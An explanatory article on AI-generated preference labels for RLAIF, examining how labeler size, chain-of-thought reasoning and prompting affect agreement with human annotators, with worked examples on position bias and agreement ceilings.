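# How model size, chain-of-thought and prompting affect the quality of AI preference labels

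## How does an AI model label preferences, and how is the quality of its labels measured?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model that comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning). Imitation training can penalize an invented fact and a badly chosen synonym equally, even though readers would not consider them equally bad. So developers also collect preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same request was judged better.

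In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a sequence of steps that much later work follows. They sampled pairs of summaries and paid human annotators to pick the better one in each pair. They then used about 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores individual summaries, to give the annotator's pick a higher score than the other summary. The policy, which is the model they wanted to improve, then wrote its own summaries, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards higher scores. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because without one it can drift into text that the reward model scores highly but people find poor.

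In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second language model, the labeler, reads the pair and picks the better response instead of a person. The reward model and the policy training stay the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study comparing the two approaches, estimated that labeling one Reddit pair cost about $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices, and about $0.67 with a human annotator. Cheap labels are of little use if people would have picked the other response, so the first thing to know about a labeler is how often it agrees with people.

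### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee and colleagues took their labelers off the shelf: general-purpose models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task. Each prompt has up to four parts. It opens with a preamble. The short version for summaries casts the model as an expert rater and requests a 1 or a 2 for the better summary. The long version resembles the guidelines human annotators get, with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality ahead of the same request. Exemplars may follow, each a worked case with its own post, pair of summaries and verdict. Then comes the pair to be judged, numbered 1 and 2, along with the post. The prompt closes on an unfinished line, "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural continuation is a digit. (The harmlessness prompt is the odd one out. Its preamble requests the *more* harmful response, so the pick has to be turned round before it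 can serve as a preference.)

The labeler never has to write the digit. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and Lee and colleagues read off the log-probabilities of two of them, "1" and "2". Call these ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. A softmax turns them into a pair of numbers that sum to one:

$$P(\text{first response}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

The chain-of-thought variants need two calls to the labeler. The first prompt replaces the unfinished line with a request for an explanation, and the labeler writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The second prompt contains that reasoning followed by the unfinished line, and the probabilities are read as before, although the digit is nearly certain if the reasoning already names a winner.

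A labeler may favor the first or second response because of its position, regardless of what the responses say. Small labelers are especially prone to this position bias. To reduce its effect, Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

As an invented example, suppose summary A comes first and the log-probabilities are −0.5 for "1" and −1.35 for "2". These are probabilities of 61% and 26%, with the other 13% spread over tokens that the method ignores. The softmax gives A 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.26) = 0.70. In the second run B comes first, and the log-probabilities are −0.6 for "1" and −1.0 for "2", or 55% and 37%. Now "2" stands for A, so A gets 0.37 / (0.55 + 0.37) = 0.40. The average is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, which is close to an even split. The labeler gave the higher probability to whichever summary came first. A labeler with no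 position bias that gave A 0.70 in the first run would also have given it 0.70 in the second.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, still judge every pair in both orders, but they score each pass against the human verdict and average the two accuracies, whereas Lee and colleagues average the probabilities first and score a single label. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, still reads answers from token probabilities. When Qwen2.5 models gave ratings from 1 to 5, the five digits together held at least 99.97% of the probability in every case, so ignoring the other tokens can make almost no difference when the prompt is clear.

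The averaged number is a soft label, and the reward model can learn from it directly. Training moves the gap between the two scores towards the value at which the logistic function of the gap equals the label. That gap is 0.2 for a label of 0.55 and 2.2 for a label of 0.9. If the label records only that A is better, training keeps widening the gap, even when A was only slightly preferred.

### Label agreement and the data behind it

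To measure quality, Lee and colleagues collected verdicts on pairs that human annotators had already judged, rounded each soft label to a plain choice, and counted matches. They called the result "AI labeler alignment"; label agreement is a plainer name for it. For D pairs,

$$\text{label agreement} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\right]$$

where P^AI holds the soft labels, p^H the annotators' picks, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 50%. The rounding discards all confidence, so in the example above the 0.55 would count exactly as much as a 0.99.

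The study covered summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The summary pairs came from the OpenAI dataset of Reddit posts. The dialogue pairs came from conversations that Anthropic had collected, in which a crowdworker had marked one of two assistant replies as more helpful and honest, or as safer. Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on a sample of 15% of the summary pairs and 10% of each dialogue set. From the summary sample, they kept only pairs on which the annotator had been very sure, with a 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale that runs from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other. This left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. The full summary set holds about 92,000 comparisons, and 15% of that is nearly 14,000, so the filter seems to have removed most of the summary sample.

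The labelers were the Large, Small and Extra-Small versions of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023. All three were instruction-tuned but had no reinforcement learning. The Large model was the default labeler, while the policies and reward models were Extra-Small. With the best prompt for each task, the Large model reached 78.0% label agreement on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

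### Why a perfect labeler would not score 100%

These figures measure agreement with human judgments, and humans disagree with one another, so a score well below 100% isn't necessarily poor. On one subset of the summary data, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. These two rates form the 73–77% range that Lee and colleagues compare with their 78%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the study behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, found similar rates. Its contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

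The rate at which human annotators agree can be used to estimate the highest score an AI labeler could get against their labels. Assume that every pair has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability q, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 75% of the time, q is about 0.85. A labeler that was always right would match an annotator exactly when the annotator was right, so it would score about 85%.

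The same reasoning runs backwards from a measured score. A labeler that is right with probability a matches the annotator with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). If that comes to 0.78 and q is 0.85, then a is about 0.90. The result shifts with the human figure that goes in:

| Two annotators agree | Score of a perfect labeler | A measured 78% means |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 84% | 91% correct |
| 75% | 85% | 90% correct |
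| 77% | 87% | 88% correct |
| 80% | 89% | 86% correct |

How far to trust this depends on the assumptions, and one of them can be checked. In the training corpus two annotators agreed 72% of the time, and a single annotator agreed with the researchers at the same rate. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three annotators instead, agreement with the researchers rose to 77%. Under independent errors the algebra gives 78%. Now take the opposite picture, in which some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are pure coin tosses. Extra votes would then be worthless, and the figure would have stayed at 72%. The data sit much closer to the first picture. It also helps that researchers who talked their comparisons over reached about 95% agreement, since that suggests many of the disagreements were oversights. (People who talk also talk each other round, so this is weaker evidence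 than it looks.)

However, some pairs are harder to label than others. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. Labelers also seem to have trouble with the same pairs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text classification rather than response pairs, shows that model–human agreement falls sharply on texts that humans disagree about. The more the disagreement is concentrated in pairs where labelers are effectively tossing a coin, the further the ceiling on a model's score falls from 85% towards the raw agreement rate of 75%. A score of 78% would be above the ceiling if it fell all the way to 75%.

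The dialogue data call for more caution. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of those pairs, reports average agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Under the formula, that implies a ceiling of roughly 75%. Yet the Extra-Small reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on the human helpfulness labels matched 76.0% of held-out human verdicts. The crowdworkers probably shared tastes that the researchers did not, and the reward model learned them, so its score does not show that it judged helpfulness flawlessly. Errors that come from shared tastes are not independent, and a labeler can gain agreement by reproducing them.

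The labeler's 78% agreement with people is not directly comparable to the 73–77% agreement among people, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the annotator was very sure, and the 73–77% from pairs of every degree of certainty. People agree more often on pairs they are sure about. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence cut-off for each annotator at the level where they expected 80% agreement with the researchers. If people agree with each other about 80% of the time on the filtered pairs, the last row of the table applies, and the PaLM 2 labeler was right about 86% of the time and agreed with people slightly less often than people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues concluded that 78% "performs well in absolute terms", which seems fair, but it doesn't show that the labeler did better than people.

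### Agreement with whom, and about what?

People still disagree when the tasks are more serious. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as reports and slide decks, and spent over an hour on the average comparison. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, only five points lower. People are also inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants saw the same pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, so the margin of error is at least ten points either way. If the 68% figure is right, a labeler that knew each person's settled preference perfectly would match a single verdict about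 80% of the time.

Only some of this disagreement is noise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators had disagreed and categorized the causes. People wanted different amounts of detail or a different layout, had different tastes in creative writing, and disagreed about whether and how the assistant should have refused a request. In such cases there may be no right answer, and the q in the formula represents only the usual verdict of a particular group of annotators.

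An AI labeler's measured agreement with people can depend greatly on which people rated the examples. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had rated separately. One labeling model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality being rated, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with those of the rest of the panel, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, and a model 64 times the size of the smallest one came no closer to those ratings. The experts had seen each other's first-round scores before settling on their own, so the panels differed in procedure as well as in people, and Narayanan does not claim that either was right.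 A label agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the annotators.

The way a dataset combines its annotators' labels also changes the agreement figure. Most of the OpenAI summary pairs carry one person's label, but many newer test sets record a majority or a median, which is easier to match. The labeler from the table that is right 90% of the time scores 78% against single annotators who are right 85% of the time, and 85% against the majority of three of them. It would be unfair to compare that second score with the 75% rate at which individual annotators agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better comparison, which holds out each human in turn, scores that person against the median of the others, and compares the model with the result. The paper applies this method to ratings of code summaries,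 commit messages and code readability. The best model from each of the original studies scored below the held-out human overall, and three frontier models from 2026 did not do consistently better.

All of these figures measure how closely labels match human preferences, which can differ from correctness. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a model can pick the correct response from a pair in which the other is incorrect, using hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It bases its labels on correctness alone, on the grounds that crowdsourced preference is a poor guide to it. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, did barely better than guessing. Human disagreement doesn't limit the achievable score on this kind of test, so 100% is a sensible target.

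Chi and colleagues measured how well AI labelers predict user preferences and judge correctness in AI-built software. On 6,858 pairs of websites, their best off-the-shelf labeler picked the one the user had voted for 69.1% of the time. When the task was to decide whether stated requirements worked in a set of games, the best accuracy was 81.6%. The two tasks have different baselines, so these results don't prove that correctness is easier to judge. Of the 412 game requirements, 323 were broken, so a judge that always answered "broken" would score 78% if the measure is plain accuracy, while random guessing on the website pairs would score 50%.

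A single comparison can also mix questions that a labeler can settle by checking with questions on which it can only guess at somebody's taste. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of human judges on overall preference 75.3% of the time. Across the labelers tested, agreement was 78–84% on whether a response met the stated requirements and 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. A single percentage for "preference" averages over both kinds of question.

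## Do larger labelers agree with people more often?

Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 labelers of three sizes on Reddit summaries, one of their three tasks. Agreement with human preferences was 62.7% for the Extra-Small model, 73.8% for Small and 78.0% for Large. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, the margin of error is under two points, so both increases are too large to be chance. Prompting mattered much less. The best prompt raised the Large model's agreement by only 1.9 points over the plainest one.

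The first step up in size raised agreement by 11.1 points and the second by 4.2. Some flattening is expected, because even a perfect labeler would agree with people only about 89% of the time if people agree with each other on 80% of these pairs. On that assumption, the three labelers were correct about 66%, 81% and 86% of the time, so the second gain is still well under half the first. Google did not publish the models' parameter counts, so the gain per doubling in size can't be calculated.

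Lee and colleagues took the trend as a hint that even larger labelers would do better. They also argued that a very large labeler need not be too expensive, since in the standard method it labels each pair only once and is not used during reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gap is position bias?

Smaller labelers were more sensitive to the order of the summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries and asked again, the Extra-Small model picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, Small on 21% and Large on 18%. On those pairs, Extra-Small chose the second summary 99% of the time and Small 91%, whereas Large chose the first 94% of the time. Because the direction of the bias differed between models, a fixed correction for one would make another more biased.

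Counting every pair in both orders, Extra-Small answered "2" about 77% of the time, whereas a labeler that guessed at random would choose each position equally often. The 56% alone could have come from guessing, because a random labeler would also keep the same position on half of all pairs.

Averaging the two orders repairs part of this. Suppose the content of the summaries shifts the log-odds towards A by d, and coming first shifts them by b (negative if the labeler favors the second position). With σ for the logistic function, the averaged label is

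$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\right]$$

The average is above one half exactly when d is above zero, however large b is. A constant position bias therefore cannot change which summary wins after averaging, but it does move the label closer to 50%. If d is 0.5, an unbiased labeler gives A a probability of 62%. With b at 3, the two runs give A 97% and 8%, which average to 52%. The rounded label is the same in both cases, but the reward model would learn a score gap of about 0.1 from the biased soft label, compared with 0.5 from the unbiased one.

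Real position bias varies, which makes the problem worse. In this test the labelers wrote new reasoning for each order, and after such reasoning a labeler often puts nearly all the probability on one digit. If A gets 99% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50.5%, which slightly favors A. That lean may come from the wording of the reasoning rather than from the summaries.

If the averaged votes were right 50% of the time on pairs where the labeler chose the same position in both orders, then Extra-Small must have matched the annotator on about 79% of the remaining pairs, Small on 80% and Large on 84% to reach their overall scores. Nearly all of the gap between the two smaller models' overall scores would then come from how often position determined their choice. However, the 79% overstates Extra-Small's ability, because the 44% of pairs on which it was consistent were probably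 the easy ones. The result also depends heavily on the 50% assumption. If the averaged votes were right 60% of the time on the inconsistent pairs, the three figures would be 66%, 77% and 82%, and position bias would explain much less of the gap.

### An earlier trend at Anthropic

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced training on AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*, and found that larger language models were more accurate at recognizing the better of two assistant replies. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on 438 pairs of replies covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also tested preference models, also called reward models, that Anthropic had trained on several hundred thousand human labels. At 52 billion parameters, the prompted language models were approaching the preference models' accuracy, especially when they reasoned first, and Bai and colleagues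 expected larger ones to be competitive.

Anthropic's researchers wrote the test's conversations and ranked the replies themselves. They took 221 pairs from an older set, on which models could already score well over 90%, and added 217 harder ones, some of which rank an evasive reply below one that is both harmless and helpful. The test was cleaner than most preference data because pairs written to have a right answer leave less room for taste than a crowdworker's choice between two ordinary replies. With only 438 pairs, the margin of error is about four points.

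### Does size still pay among recent models?

Among small models, larger labelers clearly agree with people more often. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. With reasoning mode off, accuracy on ordinary chat was 64% for the 0.6B model, 86% for 1.7B and 95% for 4B. On the hard chat pairs it was 45%, 47% and 60%. They showed every pair in both orders, so a model choosing by position alone would score exactly 50%, and the smallest model seems to have been drawn towards the worse replies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also found that larger Qwen3 models, up to 8B, judged better without reasoning, so they had less to gain from it. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), accuracy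 rose with size on four benchmarks, and larger prompted labelers were less easily swayed by planted biases.

The 4B model gave the same verdict in both orders on 83% of pairs. PaLM 2 Large had been about as consistent on summaries two years earlier, though the 4B model's pairs were different and may have been easier. Much larger models still sometimes change their verdicts when the order is swapped. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent model changed its verdict after a swap 24% of the time. That figure includes changes to or from a tie, which PaLM 2 could not declare, so it isn't directly comparable with PaLM 2 Large's 18%.

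In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared many more model sizes. They ran 21 labelers on 11,765 pairs from 17 public datasets, including the Reddit summaries and Anthropic dialogues that Lee and colleagues used. Nine of the datasets record human preferences, two record AI preferences, and six are benchmarks with their own criteria. The table shows the percentage of reference labels that each Qwen3.5 model matched. It also includes Kimi-K3, the largest labeler in the study, for comparison.

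| Labeler | All 17 datasets | JudgeBench (correctness) | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 47.9 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 40.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 59.3 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 63.8 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 66.7 | 80.5 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 70.8 | 88.3 | 67.2 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
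| Qwen3.5, 122B | 69.0 | 88.3 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 69.1 | 85.7 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 61.7 |
| Kimi-K3, 2.8T | 72.7 | 93.5 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 64.0 |

Overall agreement rises steeply with model size up to 27B and then stops rising. However, the 122B and 397B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (10B and 17B, respectively), while the 27B model uses all of its parameters. When the Qwen3.5 models are ordered by parameters used per token, agreement rises at every step, from 66.7% at 9B to 69.0% at 10B, 69.1% at 17B and 70.8% at 27B. This suggests that agreement may depend on the number of parameters in use, but the 27B model's lead is weak evidence because Cao and colleagues had used its judgments to screen the pairs.

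The scores at the bottom of the table partly reflect formatting, because a verdict that the scoring program could not read counted as an error. The labelers gave their overall verdicts in one order only, and guessing would score about 50% on the summaries, so many of the 4B model's verdicts there were probably unreadable. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from token probabilities.

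Among the strong labelers, the model's generation matters at least as much as its size. Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 1.1 points higher than Google's Gemma-4-31B, which is about ninety times smaller. Gemma-4-31B scored 4.4 points higher than Gemma-3-27B, its predecessor of nearly the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored 69.8%, below both Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B.

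*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of the open Apertus models chose a labeler to supply preferences during training. Their existing labeler, a 235B Qwen3 model, took up four computing nodes, while the newer Qwen3.6-27B fits on one. The 27B model scored 84.0% on JudgeBench against the larger model's 77.5%, and the two were about level on RewardBench 2, at 76.5% and 76.1%. The developers chose the 27B model. They had also tried Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is newer than the 235B model but uses only 3B parameters per token. It scored 65.5% on RewardBench 2, mostly because its score collapsed in the category that tests ties.

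Two other comparisons are consistent with this. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the open labelers that behaved most like human annotators had between 30B and 72B parameters, but size did not determine the ranking. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared Qwen3 models of 8B, 14B and 32B and found that size did not predict how stable their verdicts were when the prompt changed.

### Why size helps less with taste

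Increasing a labeler's size improves its judgments of correctness far more than its agreement with people's preferences. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, accuracy rose from 81.2% for the 4B model to 93.5% for Kimi-K3. The same two labelers scored 63.6% and 64.0% on votes by Chatbot Arena users, who compare replies to their own requests. On the Anthropic dialogues, every labeler in the table from 9B upward scored between 60% and 65%.

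Human disagreement limits the scores on these dialogues, but it doesn't fully explain why they are this low. The small reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human helpfulness labels scored much higher, at 76%, so people's preferences were more predictable than the labelers' scores suggest. Even PaLM 2 Large, prompted in 2023, had scored higher on both kinds of dialogue than any labeler in the table. That difference shows how poorly these percentages carry over from one study to another, but it isn't evidence that labelers have got worse, because the samples and prompts differ.

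Cao and colleagues offer an explanation. They asked each labeler which response was better and which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as detail, warmth or factual accuracy. In one pair, a user wants the best home workout routine. One reply lists exercises, and the other says that it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a trainer. All 19 labelers in the main analysis rated the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated the other reply more insightful. Yet the 19 labelers split 11 to 8 on which reply was better. Across all pairs, labelers that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the qualities, counting only answers that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped.

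A larger model may be better at identifying what is in a response, but it still has to estimate how much a given group of annotators cares about each quality. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each labeler's judgments of the qualities and learned new weights for them from a dataset's own labels. On human votes from a chatbot test called MT-Bench, the 397B model's agreement rose from 51.3% to 80.2%, though some of that gain may come from replacing verdicts that the program could not read. The average gain over all labelers and datasets was 5.5 points, or 4.0 without one dataset in which style differences were almost enough to identify the preferred response.

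The same treatment made Kimi-K3 worse on JudgeBench, where it fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted sum of qualities is evidently a poor substitute for working out which answer is right. The labelers' perceptions also differed most on correctness. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. A more capable model can judge accuracy better by knowing more, but it is much less obvious how it would learn whether strangers prefer a list of exercises or a note of caution.

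### When readers are split and labelers are not

Fiction is an extreme case of AI labelers differing from people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a reasoning model and one by a comparable model without reasoning training (GPT-5 and GPT-4o, or DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3). The readers gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models, while the AI labelers preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%). For the DeepSeek pairs, the readers gave R1 42.9% of their votes, but the labelers still chose it 95% of the time.

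Low label agreement was inevitable here, because two readers preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time. Under the formula for independent errors, even a perfect labeler would match a single reader only about 60% of the time. The one-sidedness of the labels is a greater concern for anyone building a dataset. A policy trained on them would learn that one style of fiction is almost always better, even though two readers disagreed on nearly half the pairs.

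The researchers had chosen their labelers by testing two 70B Llama models and Qwen3.5-397B against human ratings of older stories, then picking the best configuration for each of five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.644 with the human ratings. Larger models did not reliably do better at this stage either, as the best single configuration on average used Llama 3.1 70B, the oldest of the three models. But the older stories varied much more in quality than the new ones, and a labeler that can tell good stories from bad ones can still be poor at predicting which of two good stories a reader will like.

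Sentence length may explain part of this. The labelers gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5 writes much shorter sentences than GPT-4o. But the two DeepSeek models barely differ in sentence length, so it can't be the whole explanation. The near-unanimity also comes partly from turning scores into choices. The labelers rated each story separately from 1 to 5, and the reasoning models led by only 0.41 points on average, so soft labels would have looked less lopsided. The study had seven readers from one university and no frontier labelers, so it can't show how common the problem is.

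### A small labeler with training against a large one without

All of the labelers so far worked from a prompt alone. If they lack knowledge of a particular group's priorities, training on that group's labels should help more than adding parameters, and it does. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 35,156 labeled pairs from the same 17 datasets. Its agreement on the held-out pairs rose from 63.8% to 72.9%, just above the 72.7% of Kimi-K3, a model 700 times larger. Part of the gain must come from learning to answer in a readable format, which Kimi-K3 could presumably do already.

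The advertising study found a wider margin. Ai and colleagues gave their labelers three options (A, B or a tie), so guessing would score about 33%. Without a "sponsored" label on the advertisement, Qwen3-8B matched 36.5% of the human verdicts before training and 55.8% after training on human preferences, while the best frontier model matched 50.3%. With the label, the trained 8B model led by 50.5% to 48.1%. A majority vote of all eight frontier models also scored below the trained model in both conditions. One reason is that nearly all of the frontier models favored putting the advertisement at the end of the answer, with or without a label. People preferred the end only when there was a label, and otherwise preferred it late in the body of the answer. General training is unlikely to cover such a narrow question of taste, which favors a specialized model.

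Training also narrows the gap between small labelers and larger ones. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how accurately Qwen3 models judged whether responses met each item of a rubric. Its six set-ups varied in fine-tuning and in whether the verdict came from written text, token probabilities or a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations). Across these set-ups, accuracy ranged from 37% to 82% for the 0.6B model and from 85% to 91% for the 8B model. A small model may contain much of the information needed for a good verdict even when its prompted answers don't reflect it.

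Larger labelers still agree with people more often after training, but by a smaller margin. With the full training set, the 4B, 9B and 27B Qwen3.5 models in Cao and colleagues' study reached 72.9%, 73.5% and 75.7%. The gap between the smallest and largest shrank from 7.0 points to 2.7. The improvement from training depends on having many labels. With only 256 per dataset, or 4,352 in all, the 4B model gained 1.9 points and the 9B model lost 0.3. A developer therefore needs thousands of human labels, which AI feedback was meant to replace, to beat a large prompted labeler this way.

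## Does reasoning before the verdict make labels more accurate?

A developer who lacks thousands of human labels can still try to get better labels from an off-the-shelf model by having it reason before it answers. Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2 Large, asking for an explanation in one call and a verdict in a second. For summaries, they asked the model to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in its explanation.

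The table shows label agreement in percent, without reasoning and then with it.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1 → 77.5 | 67.8 → 69.1 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4 → 78.0 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 70.1 → 70.1 |
| Detailed preamble, one exemplar | 76.2 → 77.4 | 67.6 → 67.4 | 71.5 → 69.9 |
| Detailed preamble, two exemplars | 76.3 → 76.8 | 67.3 → 67.4 | 71.6 → 69.2 |

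Lee and colleagues found that chain-of-thought raised agreement on summaries in all four comparisons. On helpfulness, it produced a notable gain only with the short preamble. On harmlessness, it helped once, made no difference once and hurt twice, and the best prompt did not use it. They write in their introduction that chain-of-thought "consistently improves alignment", but they describe the results more fairly later in the paper, where they say "generally" instead and note that reasoning helped the dialogue tasks only with the short preamble.

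The three gains with the short preamble are unlikely to be due to chance, because they are nearly identical and together cover roughly 10,000 pairs. Each gain alone is close to what chance could produce. Reasoning turns some wrong labels right and some right ones wrong, so a gain of 1.4 points on 3,500 pairs means a net 49 more correct labels. If reasoning changed 10% of the labels, the margin of error on that gain would be about one point, and if it changed 20%, about one and a half points. The three results with the detailed preamble average 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

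The gains from the detailed preamble and from reasoning seem to overlap. On summaries, the preamble alone added 1.3 points, reasoning alone added 1.4, and both together added only 1.9. One likely reason is that the request for an explanation lists the same four qualities that the detailed preamble defines. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from telling the labeler what to look for.

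### Models trained to reason

PaLM 2 Large was not trained with reinforcement learning, which is how most newer models learn to reason. Those models train on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code, and learn to write long chains of reasoning before they reply. Some of them, including the Qwen3 family, have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without reasoning.

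Jayarao and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, using the same prompt with reasoning mode off and on. The table shows accuracy in percent for each mode.

| RewardBench category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64 → 83 | 86 → 93 | 95 → 96 |
| Hard chat | 45 → 47 | 47 → 60 | 60 → 79 |
| Safety | 48 → 48 | 72 → 72 | 84 → 88 |
| Reasoning (maths and code) | 52 → 70 | 66 → 87 | 77 → 96 |
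| Average of the four | 52 → 62 | 68 → 78 | 79 → 90 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points for every model, several times the gain Lee and colleagues found. Accuracy on maths and code rose by about 20 points at each size, but safety accuracy barely changed except in the 4B model. A safety verdict depends largely on what a policy allows, which a model cannot work out by reasoning more. Giving the 4B model a written safety rubric, with reasoning mode off, raised its accuracy from 84% to 95%.

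The benefit was not limited to English. In a multilingual version of the benchmark, reasoning mode raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%.

Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to the order of the responses. On maths and code, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 76% to 96%. This alone could have raised accuracy, because a verdict that changes with the order scores only 50%. But most of the gain must have come from better judgment. If the consistent verdicts had been no more accurate than before, accuracy on maths and code would have risen from 77% to about 84%, not the 96% it reached. On hard chat, the same calculation accounts for only one point of the 19-point gain. These estimates are rough because the consistency figures come from a sample of 1,000 pairs.

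Reasoning also reduced the influence of other distractions. When a second model padded the worse response, the 4B labeler kept its original verdict 74% of the time without reasoning and 83% with it. When the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the figures were 87% and 92%.

In a further test, Jayarao and colleagues left reasoning mode off and gave the 4B model a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 9 points on maths and code and by 10 on hard chat, about half of what reasoning mode had added. This suggests that reasoning helps partly by producing an answer to compare against, so a labeler that already has a good one gains less from it.

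The overhead of reasoning depends on how it is measured. Jayarao and colleagues counted all computation and found that reasoning mode needed 1.8 times as much as non-reasoning mode on average for the 4B model, though 4.3 times as much for the 0.6B model on maths and code. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens the model wrote and found much larger ratios of about 6 for the 4B and 8B models and 19 for the 1.7B model. The ratios probably differ because a labeler has to read two long responses in either mode, which takes up much of the total computation but doesn't add to the tokens written.

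### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with reasoning mode on and off. The largest gains from reasoning were again in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The comparison is a slightly harder test of reasoning mode because the prompt used with it off still asked for a short explanation before the verdict.

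They describe three patterns, each with an example. Reasoning helps when the labeler has to verify something. One JudgeBench problem depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The answer is eight, because that range has seven multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes a second factor. Without reasoning, the labeler chose the response with the more detailed explanation, although that response had miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With reasoning, it did the calculation itself and chose the other response.

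Reasoning before the verdict is unnecessary when the difference between two responses is obvious. In one comparison, one response attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The labeler picked the iron oxide response with and without reasoning.

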